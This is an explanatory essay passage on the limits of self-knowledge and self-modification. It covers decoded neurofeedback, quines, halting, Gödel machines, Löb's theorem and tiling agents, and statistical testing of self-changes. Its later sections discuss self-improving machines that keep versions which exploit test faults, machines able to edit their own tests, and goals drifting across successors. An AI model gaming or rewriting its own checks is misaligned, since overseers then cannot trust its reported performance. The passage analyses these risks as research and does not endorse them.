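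Therapy can change personality as a side effect. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* describes a meta-analysis of 207 clinical studies in which traits changed markedly over an average of 24 weeks. The main change was a fall in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or low. Most of the change came in the first few weeks, so some of it may have been recovery from a bad period rather than a change in personality.

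Metacognitive therapy tries to change people's beliefs about their own thinking. In 2018 Nicoline Normann and Nexhmedin Morina combined the results of 25 studies, which included 780 patients. Patients who had the therapy improved by 2.06 standard deviations more than patients on waiting lists. They also did better than patients who had other cognitive or behavioural therapies, by 0.69 standard deviations at the end of treatment and 0.37 at follow-up. The comparison with other therapies is more informative, because people on a waiting list receive no attention and have little reason to expect improvement. Many of the trials were small, and an improvement in symptoms doesn't prove that a change of belief caused it.

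### Control without self-knowledge

Unlike the people in all these cases, people undergoing decoded neurofeedback do not know what they are trying to change. A computer looks for a chosen pattern in a person's brain activity and rewards her when the pattern appears, without telling her what it is.

Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, used this method to change how confident people felt. Seventeen people first lay in a brain scanner and watched moving dots. They judged whether the dots were drifting left or right and rated their confidence from 1 ("guess") to 4 ("totally sure"). The researchers kept the task hard enough that people were right about 75% of the time. They then trained a program to tell high confidence from low using activity in four regions at the front and side of the brain.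 For each region, the program calculated:

f = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_Dx_D

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The x values are activity levels at D small points in the region, and the θ values are the weights the program has learned. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the person is highly confident. When f is 0, p is 0.5, so the program's output doesn't indicate whether the person is highly confident.

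Ten people went on to the neurofeedback. The researchers had excluded those whose confidence the program could not read well enough, and some others did not return. On each trial, participants tried to make a disc on a screen as large as possible by changing their brain activity in any way they could, and a larger disc earned them more money. The disc's size depended on how closely their brain activity matched a target pattern, but the researchers did not tell them that the pattern was related to confidence. Participants did about 160 trials a day for two days with high confidence as the target and two days with low confidence, with at least a week between the two targets. Half the group started with high confidence and half with low.

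Participants repeated the dot task outside the scanner before and after each pair of training days. Confidence rose after nine of the ten high-confidence trainings and fell after seven of the ten low-confidence ones. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 20 would have gone in the intended direction about 0.6% of the time. Using a model, the researchers estimated that high-confidence training in the first week raised confidence by 0.37 points on the four-point scale. Low-confidence training had about a third as much effect, and training in the second week had about a fifth as much as in the first. Participants judged the dots as accurately as before.

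The participants did not seem to know how they had done it. One said he had been counting, another that he had focused on the disc, and another that he had been thinking about food. The researchers could not reach one of the ten participants, but they asked the other nine to guess which target had come first, and five guessed correctly.

The participants exercised this control without self-knowledge. They could see from the size of the disc how well they were doing, but they had no idea what it measured. In Koch's terms, the change was blind. The participants did the learning, but the researchers chose the target and a computer evaluated each attempt.

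People's self-knowledge may even have got worse. Confidence rose mainly for wrong answers, and meta-d′ fell after the high-confidence training, so people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Meta-d′ did not change after the low-confidence training, but the difference between the two trainings was not statistically significant.

The experiment was small, the experimenter knew which training each person was receiving, and the calculation of the odds treated two results from the same person as if they were independent. The evidence that training lowered confidence is only just significant, and it depends on scaling up the second week's results to allow for that week's weaker training. Months after the experiment, Cortese and colleagues asked participants about the order of the targets, but by then participants may have forgotten what they once suspected. The researchers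 had only nine answers, so they could easily have missed partial awareness.

A later trial blinded the experimenters as well as the participants. In *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*, Cushing, Lau and colleagues recruited people who feared at least two kinds of animal. A computer picked one animal as the target and another for comparison. To train the program that detected each animal's brain pattern, the researchers used data from people without the phobia, so participants did not have to look at the animals beforehand. Rewarding participants for brain patterns associated with the target reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in reacting to threats, when they saw pictures of it. The response to the comparison animal fell less. Participants could not identify the target, and they reported as much fear of it as before.

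The effect on the amygdala was modest. By the end, its responses to the two animals did not differ significantly. The main analysis included only 18 people instead of the planned 30, and there was no follow-up, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. In *PTSD therapy with fMRI-decoded neurofeedback bypassing conscious exposure*, Chiba, Ide and colleagues (2025) say the evidence for the method is limited to laboratories and small numbers of patients. They plan a double-blind trial with 58 people with post-traumatic stress disorder.

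Participants in ordinary neurofeedback know what they are trying to do, but they don't always learn to control their brain activity. In *Subjective regulation success mediates the influence of neurofeedback performance on mood*, Klöbl, Robinson and colleagues (2026) gave 25 healthy people six sessions in which to raise or lower activity in two regions linked to emotion. They did not improve with training, but their mood still depended on how successful they felt. The decoded method avoids part of this problem when people don't know what effect to expect.

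### Insight without change

People can also understand a problem and still be unable to do anything about it. The phobia trial used diagnostic interviews based on an edition of the psychiatric manual that required adults with a phobia to recognise that their fear was excessive. Knowing that a spider is harmless had not made them less afraid of it. Similarly, someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and knows they are equal still sees the line with outward-pointing fins as longer.

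Daniel Kahneman spent decades studying errors of judgement, but wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that his intuitions were as prone to overconfidence as before, though he had become better at recognising situations in which errors were likely. This is one man's account of himself, and debiasing experiments show that others can improve. His experience also suggests that even when insight can't correct an intuition, it can help a person decide when to distrust it.

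### Why changing oneself is hard

One explanation for these limits is that people cannot use a description of their brain to change it directly. Koch's example of a woman who cannot use a map of her brain to adjust a synapse is conceptual, not experimental, but nobody has shown that people can make such a change directly. Decoded neurofeedback lets people reach a specified pattern of brain activity indirectly, by trial and error. They needed a scanner and a computer to track their progress, and hundreds of trials still produced only a small change.

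Experiments also suggest that many changes need repetition. Automaticity builds up over weeks, and suppressed words become harder to recall with each attempt to block them. Explanations for why learning is slow are more speculative. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued that parts of the brain learn slowly so that new learning doesn't overwrite old knowledge. They had good evidence from artificial neural networks, which can lose old knowledge when they learn something new too quickly, and their theory also explains some features of amnesia. It doesn't explain why people changed most in the first few weeks of therapy.

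Mental skills may also depend on one another, so changing one could damage others. Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that stable complex systems tend to consist of parts that interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with each other, which stops a local change from spreading. Koch adds that changes at higher levels affect more of what follows. If a person changes how she detects mistakes, she may lose the ability to notice that the change was bad. She can imagine the consequences or try the change out for a while, but she can't test it on a copy of herself. The risk of such damage is a plausible reason for a mind to resist deep changes, but these arguments don't show that human minds resist them for that reason.

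Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that some kinds of access to one's own mind would be dangerous. If people could switch on the pleasure of success whenever they liked, they would no longer need to succeed at anything. He suggested that evolution had therefore kept such controls out of reach.

Animal experiments support the first part of this idea. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever repeatedly to stimulate certain areas of their own brains. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a limited time each day to choose between a lever for food and one for stimulation, and some chose stimulation until they starved. The claim about evolution remains conjecture. People may lack direct control of their reward systems because such control would have harmed their ancestors,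 or because they lack direct control of almost everything else in their brains.

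## Whether any system can contain a complete model of itself

A person who could see and adjust every part of her brain might still be unable to understand it. In a 1977 book, George Pugh credited his father, Emerson, with saying around 1938 that if the human brain were simple enough for people to understand, people would be too simple to understand it. If that is right, the limit is a logical one and applies to every machine too.

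A mind's ability to understand things need not rise in step with the difficulty of understanding that mind, although the saying assumes it does. Doubling a computer's memory doubles what it can store but hardly lengthens a description of its design, because the new memory cells are the same as the old. A simple computer can also run any program that a complicated one can, given enough memory and time. The human brain may still be too complicated for people to understand, even when they work together and write down what they learn, but that would not show that every mind is unable to understand itself.

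A related argument compares self-knowledge to a map. In 1899 the philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England laid out on English ground. Because the map is part of England, it must contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain a smaller one, without end. A full model of a brain inside that brain would seem to need the same endless series. But the series arises because a map has a separate mark for every feature of the land. In a written description, one passage can describe several features, since a reader can use it more than once.

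"Complete self-knowledge" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a system has a full description of how it is built, knows its exact current state, can predict everything it will do, or understands why it works. Each has different limits.

### A program that contains its own text

Consider this instruction:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

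Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction. The same can be done in Python, a common programming language:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half of the line stores a template under the name `s`. The second half fills in the template with itself and prints the result. Python replaces `%r` with the template in quotation marks and `%%` with a single `%`, so the output is the entire program, character for character. The template has 21 characters and the program has 41, so a part about half the size of the whole is enough to produce a complete description of the whole.

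Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) pictures a quine as two half-programs that print each other. Printing is only one possible use of the text. This version counts its own characters and prints the answer, 51:

```
s = 's = %r; print(len(s %% s))'; print(len(s % s))
```

In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved that the same trick works for any task. In words, his recursion theorem says that for anything a computer can do with the text of a program, some program does it with its own text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a formal version. Take any procedure f that turns every program into another program. Then there is a program e such that:

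φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φₑ is the function that program e computes, and ≃ means that two programs give the same results for every input. Program e therefore behaves as if f had already rewritten it. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out that Kleene had in essence constructed a self-reproducing program before anyone had built a computer.

In the late 1940s John von Neumann used the same idea to design a machine that could build a copy of itself from loose parts. Zhang and colleagues describe its three components: a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller that runs the other two. The blueprint describes these components but not itself. The controller starts the copier, then has the constructor build a new machine from one copy of the blueprint, and attaches the other copy to the result.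 This avoids Royce's endless series because the machine uses the blueprint once as instructions and once as an object to duplicate.

A system can also look up its own description instead of storing a second copy. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) describes a set of tiles that simulates itself, so that large blocks of tiles fit together by the same rules as single tiles. Each block runs a program that refers to its own text. To get one of its own bits, the program reads it from where the program is already written in the block.

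Whether such a description is complete depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The Python quine contains its own text but not that of the Python interpreter that runs it. A larger program could include the interpreter, and a computer can store the circuit diagrams of its own processor. Each addition takes up memory, but none starts a regress. The recursion theorem does not show that any particular system has its own description. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have such complete access to themselves.

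### Running a model of oneself

A program with access to its own text can also run it. Zhang and colleagues apply the recursion theorem to a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, and obtain a program that simulates itself. The mathematician Nigel Cutland called this program "introspection", though it has little to do with what philosophers mean by the word.

The regress seems to return here, because the simulated program is also running a simulation. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation* (2022) uses this point to argue that nobody could simulate a universe from inside it, however powerful computers become. An intelligent species inside the simulation would build its own simulation, and so on. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, using Kleene's theorem to prove that a universe can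 contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including that computer, if two conditions hold. A computer must be able to calculate everything that happens in the universe, and the universe must be able to contain a general-purpose computer whose memory can always grow. Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets these conditions.

A computer can simulate itself despite this nesting because each simulation lags behind the one that contains it. Suppose a computer takes two minutes to simulate each minute of its own activity. After 64 minutes, its simulation has reached minute 32. The simulation inside that one has reached minute 16, and the ones nested further in have reached minutes 8, 4, 2 and 1. Since each simulation takes some time to set up, only a few have started at any moment, and the computer never has to complete an infinite series. It does need more and more memory,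 because at minute 64 it has to hold its full state from minute 32, so a computer with a fixed memory would eventually run out.

The lag also prevents the computer from predicting its own future by exact simulation. A step-by-step simulator takes at least one step of its own for each step it simulates, plus some to set up, so after n steps it has simulated fewer than n. A faster processor does not help if it is part of the system, because the simulation must then include that processor too.

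Predicting what a program will do does not always require running it. If a program counts to a billion one number at a time and then stops, anyone can say what its last number will be. A system might therefore find short cuts for predicting much of its own behaviour, but no short cut can work for every system.

### Predictions that a system can defy

Imagine a robot that must turn left or right. Before it moves, a display shows a prediction of which way it will turn, and the robot reads the display and turns the other way. Let the prediction p be 0 for left and 1 for right, and let a be what the robot does, so that:

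a = 1 − p

The prediction is correct only if p = a. Since a = 1 − p, this would require p = ½. But p can only be 0 or 1, so the prediction is always wrong.

The proof makes no assumption about how the predictor works, so it holds however much speed, memory or information the predictor has, and whether the predictor is inside the robot or outside. An engineer who reads the same display and does not tell the robot the prediction can still predict every turn correctly. The robot could even contain an accurate statement of its own rule, "turn the opposite way to the display", although no display could correctly show the robot's next turn.

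The proof covers only systems that can consult a prediction and act against it. If the robot obeyed the display, every prediction would be correct. A probabilistic forecast can also be accurate where a definite prediction fails. If the display gives a probability p of turning right and the robot turns right with probability 1 − p, a forecast of ½ is accurate. But if the robot always turns left when p is ½ or more and always turns right when p is less, no forecast is accurate.

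The same argument rules out a general shortcut for predicting what programs will do. Suppose some method could work out, in at most half a million steps, what answer any short program will give within its first million steps. A programmer could use Kleene's theorem to write a short program that applies this method to its own text and then gives the opposite answer. The program would finish in little more than half a million steps, so the method would be wrong about it.

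Removing the time limit leads to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this correctly for every program. If one existed, a program could apply it to its own text, run forever if the result was "stops", and stop if the result was "runs forever".

This does not make any particular program unknowable. The quine, for example, stops after printing one line. A checker can also be right about many programs and answer "don't know" about the rest, and programmers can write in restricted languages in which every program is certain to stop. Real computers have finite memory, and one with N bits and no outside input has at most 2ᴺ states. If it runs for longer than 2ᴺ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. A larger computer could therefore settle every case by waiting that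 long, but even 300 bits have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so in practice this method would take too long. Even with enough time, a machine bound to do the opposite of whatever it predicts could not predict its own act correctly.

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose a general method could tell whether a program ever prints the number 7. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q with its output switched off and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 exactly when Q stops, so the method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "print", because a checker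 can read the text.

In a related result on self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues prove that no general method can decide whether a change to a program makes it better. As with halting, the result still allows answers about particular changes. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, separately limits what a system can prove about its own reasoning.

### Measuring oneself from inside

A program's text can stay the same while it runs, but its state changes at every step. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proves that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. He treats a measurement as a link between the system's state and the observer's state. If the observer is part of the system, the system's state determines the observer's state. The central point, as *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness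 in Quantum Measurements* (2012) explains, is that the observer cannot tell two states of the system apart if both leave the observer in the same state.

A small example shows why there must be such states. Suppose a system has three bits and the observer consists of the first two. The whole system has eight possible states, but the observer has only four. When the system is in state 010 or 011, the observer is in state 01, and nothing in it indicates what the third bit is. The third bit could send a signal to the observer, but the signal would overwrite something the observer had stored.

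The proof assumes that the rest of the system can vary while the observer stays the same. If the third bit always matched the first, the whole would have only four possible states, and the observer could distinguish them all. A system with a lot of built-in repetition can therefore represent more of its own state than its size suggests. The proof also assumes that the observer is only a part of the system. Treating the whole system as the observer wouldn't give it knowledge of itself just because each of its states differs from every other, since a stone is also always in its own exact state and has no such knowledge.

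Breuer's theorem holds in both classical and quantum physics, and for random as well as predictable systems. One of his conclusions about the quantum case is disputed. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), Breuer also assumed that averaging over everything outside the observer gives the observer's state, and concluded from this that an observer inside a system could not detect certain differences between quantum states. The paper disputes that conclusion. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* disputes it too, but accepts the basic theorem. The bit-counting argument in the example doesn't depend on this dispute.

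### Copies and approximations

Engineers can pause a program, copy its exact state and examine the copy for as long as they like. A program could do the same to a part of itself. Some of the limits on self-knowledge then disappear, and others disappear if an approximate answer is good enough.

| Type of self-knowledge | Limit | With a paused copy | With an approximate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a full description | Memory only | Little changes | Takes less memory |
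| Knowing one's present state | No part can distinguish every state of the whole | Exact knowledge of a past state, if the copy fits in the examiner's memory | Rough readings of the whole are possible |
| Predicting one's behaviour | Defiance, the lag in exact simulation, and the lack of any general method | Exact for a limited run of the copy, if its inputs are known and it does not see the prediction | Often right, but a system can still defy a prediction it consults |
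| Understanding why one works | No known proof that it is impossible | Allows experiments on the copy | Usually enough |

If a system examines a copy of itself, the copy does not change during the reading. But whatever examines the copy needs room for both the copy and its own workings, so it cannot hold an exact copy of everything, including itself. Two halves of a system could take turns pausing and examining each other, which would eventually cover every part, though never all at the same moment.

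A program can also run a copy of one of its parts for an hour with known inputs to learn exactly what that part would do in that time. But if the program then uses the result to make its decision, it has information the copy lacked, and it may act differently from the copy. If the copy is still running after an hour, the run also doesn't show whether it would ever stop.

Approximation helps more when a system needs to know its present state. A laptop that dims its screen when its battery runs low needs only one reading, and an enormous number of physical states produce the same reading. The model that Conant and Ashby required for control does not have to be complete either.

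Understanding nearly always involves approximation. A mechanic understands an engine without following every molecule of fuel, and would understand it less well if she tried to. The quine, by contrast, contains its complete text but no explanation of why the text works. Emerson Pugh's saying could still be true of a particular mind if even the shortest useful explanation of how that mind works were too long for it to use. That depends on how the mind is organised and what it can store outside itself.

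### Why people do not notice their self-model

People have a self-model, but they rarely experience it as a model. Metzinger (2005), summarizing his book *Being No One* in *Précis*, proposes that this is why people feel like selves. He calls a conscious representation transparent if attention cannot reach the earlier stages of processing that produced it. Someone who looks at a page sees the page, not a representation of it. In the same way, people look through their self-model and take its contents for themselves. Metzinger concludes that selves do not exist, only organisms that mistake their self-models for selves.

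He offers two reasons why minds might have evolved this way. First, a system that modelled itself as currently modelling itself would start the regress of nested self-models, which would soon use up all its resources. A transparent self-model stops the regress because the system treats the model as real and does not go on to represent it as a model. Second, a brain has limited time and neural resources, and it saves both by keeping the details of its processing out of view.

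The regress is easier to stop than this suggests. A map can carry the label "This is a map" without containing a smaller map, and a self-model could carry a similar label. Even a system that simulated its own modelling could follow a fixed rule to stop after one or two levels, as people and programs do to avoid endlessly deciding whether to decide. Metzinger describes transparency as one simple and efficient way to break the loop, which leaves room for others.

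The argument from limited resources is stronger, but it doesn't require the hidden stages to be permanently inaccessible. A system could ignore them most of the time and inspect them when something went wrong. Metzinger presents his account as a hypothesis about evolution and notes that researchers knew little about the brain processes behind a transparent self-model.

The human self-model is not entirely transparent either. People usually recognise that their own reasoning might be mistaken. Emotions can lose their transparency, as when someone betrayed by a friend realises that her certainty about him was only a belief. A lucid dreamer recognises that the world around her is a product of her mind but still takes her dream self to be real. Metzinger says he could not have written the *Précis* if his whole self-model had been transparent. He also distinguishes what people can attend to from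 what they can learn in theory. For example, a neuroscientist can study stages of processing that she cannot observe in herself.

Thomas Metzinger predicts that if a person's entire self-model became recognisable as a model, the feeling of being a self would disappear, though information about the body and mind could remain. If he is right, a machine that represented all of its self-model as a model could know itself accurately without any sense of being someone.

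## Whether a system can verify changes to itself

A machine with a full description of its own code still has to decide which changes to make. No general method can judge every change, but for a particular change the machine can look for a proof that the new version is better, or try the new version out.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer designed to rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The starting software has two parts. One works on the machine's task and can be any existing learning program. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements.

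The searcher reasons from axioms, statements that it takes as true without proof. They describe the hardware, the starting software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that puts a value on the machine's future rewards and costs. The software can contain its own description, as a quine does. The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program for changing the software and starts a proof about it.
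2. It extends the proof only by adding an axiom, a logical consequence of earlier lines, or a reading of the machine's own memory.
3. It checks whether the last line states that running the candidate at a certain time would bring higher expected utility than carrying on with the present software.
4. If so, and if that time has not passed, the machine waits until then and runs the candidate. Otherwise the search continues.

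The candidate may also replace the proof searcher. Carrying on without switching includes searching for better candidates, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal. He means that, if the axioms are consistent, the machine could not expect to do better by waiting for a later candidate, not that the new software is the best anyone could write.

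Some of these proofs would be short. Suppose a robot earns a reward each time it presses a lever, but its initial software begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A few axioms might be enough to prove that it should skip the set-up and start pressing. The proof only has to show that skipping the set-up has higher utility than keeping it, without calculating either utility exactly.

Most useful changes to a system can't in practice be proved to be improvements. An engineer might redesign a robot's vision so that it recognises more faces, but whether the redesign works depends on facts about faces and lighting that nobody can derive from known axioms. The designers can supply axioms about probabilities instead, but then the proof is only as reliable as those probabilities.

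Finding a proof can also take too long. Schmidhuber's searcher tests small proof-writing programs, and its running time grows with Kˡ, where K is the number of available instructions and l is the length of the program it needs. If there are 10 available instructions and the needed program is 20 instructions long and runs for 1,000 steps, the search could take about 10²³ steps, or about 3 million years at a billion steps a second. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited time the machine could not prove every real improvement.

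Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a benefit exists, humans cannot do much either. But engineers often adopt changes because experiments went well, without proving that the changes help. A Gödel machine can use observations in its proofs, but it needs axioms that determine what those observations imply.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A machine that relies on proofs would like to know that whatever it proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how little of this assurance a formal system can give itself. Let T be a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, let T ⊢ φ mean that T proves the statement φ, and let □φ be the statement "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

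If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T already proves φ. When φ is 0 = 1, the quoted statement amounts to "T is consistent", so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem this creates for a machine that wants to build a successor, which they called the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through a simple case. An agent has a safe default action and takes a different one only if it can prove in T that the alternative is at least as good. It considers replacing itself with a new version that has an equally good default and follows the same rule. To approve the new version, it would reason like this:

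1. The successor will either take its default action or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good, then it is.
3. Therefore the successor will do at least as well as its default.

The agent can prove the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step requires T to prove that its own proofs about every action the successor might take are correct. By Löb's theorem, T can do this only if it already proves that every possible action, however disastrous, is at least as good as the default. A sensible T does not prove that, so the agent cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

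The agent could do without the second step if it knew exactly what the successor would do, because it could then evaluate those actions directly. But one reason to build a successor is that it will find solutions the agent cannot. In a later paper, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces, Fallenstein and Soares call reasoning about a more intelligent successor "Vingean reflection", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked.)

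Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle affects Gödel machines too. A Gödel machine cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they were, its searcher could prove anything and might by luck adopt the best possible software. The machine therefore has trouble proving that any change is strictly better than carrying on. The lever example may avoid this difficulty, because pressing at once earns the maximum reward and any delay loses some of it.

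Adding the second step as an axiom would be worse. An agent whose only goal is to press a button at some point could reason that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or prove that a later successor will. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. Every successor reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Without the extra axiom, Löb's theorem blocks this bad argument along with the good one, so the agent presses the button.

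### What the partial solutions give up

One way around the obstacle is to let each agent trust a slightly weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven such rewrites the successor uses T₀, and the sequence has no weaker system for the next one to use.

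Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems in which each trusts the next. The trust covers only claims that something holds at every time t, where a computer could check the claim for any given t. One example is "up to time t, the machine has not destroyed the world". "Somebody will eventually press the button" is not a claim of this kind, so the agent cannot use this trust to justify procrastinating. Many goals fit the restriction, including a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less. Fallenstein and Soares consider this approach more promising but regard the general problem as open.

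A designer might instead tell the agent to accept any successor that it can prove reliable on the assumption that T is sound, meaning that everything T proves is true. Mathematicians often accept such conditional proofs, but the designer then has to take the soundness of T on trust. If the successor is to follow the same rule, the agent has to trust T together with the new assumption, and Löb's theorem also applies to that larger system.

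An agent "tiles" if it produces successors of its own kind, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The program cannot prove that it is safe itself, but a small change to its design makes this possible.

Other approaches give up certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them, such as a 10% chance that a distant digit of π is 7. The program treats its probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. As a result, it learns to trust its later self. Roughly, given that it will later assign a statement a probability above 90%, it assigns about 90%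 now.

Löb's theorem concerns proof, not degrees of belief, so it does not rule out this kind of trust. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no set time by which the probabilities become reliable, and the program is far too slow for practical use. The program is also a method for forming beliefs, so it does not by itself show that an agent would approve a particular successor.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers agents that choose by expected utility, and defines trust as not wanting to modify a later version of oneself when one could. If an agent can choose its response to every possible situation in one calculation, it gains nothing by modifying itself later, provided its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how its code works. No realistic agent could make that calculation.

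An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or a red button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press green the other time with probability q, pressing green now earns $10q on average and pressing red earns $5(1 − q). When q is below ⅓, it presses red, even though pressing green both times would earn twice as much as pressing red both times.

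To prove that such an agent would not want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never falls into this kind of trap. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it nearly amounts to assuming the trust they want to explain. They then look for weaker assumptions. They present all their results as mathematical sketches.

### Testing in place of proof

Engineers usually find out whether a change works by trying it. A test needs no axioms about faces or lighting, and Löb's theorem does not apply to it, but small improvements take many trials to detect. Suppose the old version of a program succeeds half the time and the new one succeeds 52% of the time. An engineer wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power). The number of independent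 trials she needs for each version is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for the chosen significance and power. With rates of 0.50 and 0.52, n = 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800.

| Success rate of new version (old version: 50%) | Trials needed for each version |
|---|---|
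| 60% | about 385 |
| 55% | about 1,560 |
| 52% | about 9,800 |
| 51% | about 39,200 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Giving both versions the same questions can reduce that number if they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. A machine that answers a question in a second could complete 9,800 trials in under three hours, but a robot that needs a day for each trial would take almost 27 years.

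Rare disasters are harder to rule out by testing. A program that fails once in every 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without failing. The risk also grows as changes accumulate. If each accepted change has an independent 1% chance of hiding a serious fault, 100 changes have a 63% chance of hiding at least one. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving machines to use formal proof when they need very high confidence in some property of a successor's code. For example, a machine could prove that a new version never writes outside its own area of memory, and then test whether that version is more useful.

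Repeated testing creates a further problem. Suppose a machine tries 100 changes that make no difference and tests each one at the 5% level. Half of the false alarms will favour the new version, so each change has a 2.5% chance of looking better. The chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%.

Reusing the same questions to test every change makes the results less reliable. If 1,000 versions guess the answers to the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best will probably score about 55%. A machine that keeps the top scorer has only chosen a lucky version, and its score will fall back to about 50% on new questions. If each round starts from the previous winner, small changes that happen to suit those questions can accumulate.

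Selection also rewards versions that exploit faults in the test. If a test checks a sorting program on ten fixed lists, a version that has memorised the ten answers gets full marks and may run faster than one that can sort. This requires no intent to cheat, because a random change that exploits the test scores well, so the machine keeps it and builds on it. The more versions a machine tries, the more likely it is to find such a change.

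One precaution is to limit the total risk of error across all the tests. A simple budget might allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in the first test, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous chance in each test after that, keeping the total within 5%. Later tests then need stronger evidence. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system with a fixed error budget of this general kind. The system can change only a small add-on and the code around a frozen language model, and it accepts a change only if a statistical check produces a certificate that people can audit.

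This is safer but allows less freedom, because the checks can only select among things the frozen model could already do. An error budget limits how often a change passes by chance alone, but it cannot repair a bad test. The version that memorised ten answers scores higher because of what it memorised, not by chance. To catch it, the designers need new questions or a different kind of test, and a machine that can edit its own tests could remove both.

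### Changing the standard

Every method so far judges changes by some standard, such as a utility function, a set of axioms or a test score. A fully self-modifying system could change this standard too. Koch argues that any determinate judgement needs some standard that stays fixed while the system makes it. If the system uses its old standard to approve a new one, the old standard is the fixed one. If it uses something else, that becomes the fixed standard, and any change to it would have to be judged in turn.

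A standard that is fixed during one judgement can itself be judged in the next, so Koch does not conclude that a system must have a permanent core. Suppose a program judges its work by accuracy and clarity. It uses its standard of accuracy to revise its standard of clarity, then uses the new standard of clarity to revise its standard of accuracy. It has now replaced both, although one stayed fixed during each revision.

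A machine that checks each new criterion only against its current one might end up with a criterion that the first would reject. Suppose it adopts a new criterion only if the two agree in 99% of cases. After 50 such changes, the latest criterion could disagree with the original in half of all cases, even though each change passed the check. A designer who wants the original goals to survive has to keep the original criterion fixed and compare each new version with it. Logic doesn't require a machine to do this, so any permanent core would come from a design choice.

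In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) asks what makes a later version of a system the same system if it can change how it recognises itself. Perrier treats the system's possible states as vectors and its activities as operations on them. U updates the system, D applies the tests it uses to tell its features apart, and R produces its description of itself. The commutator [U, R] = UR − RU is the difference between updating the description and describing the updated system. If it is zero, both give the same result, and the self-description carries over from one version to the next.

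Perrier's main theorem covers systems whose self-description is built from the tests, together with operations that commute with U. For these systems:

[U, R] = A₁[U, D]B₁ + A₂[U, D]B₂ + …

The As and Bs depend on how the description is built. If an update disturbs the tests, [U, D] is not zero, and the disturbance usually spreads to the self-description.

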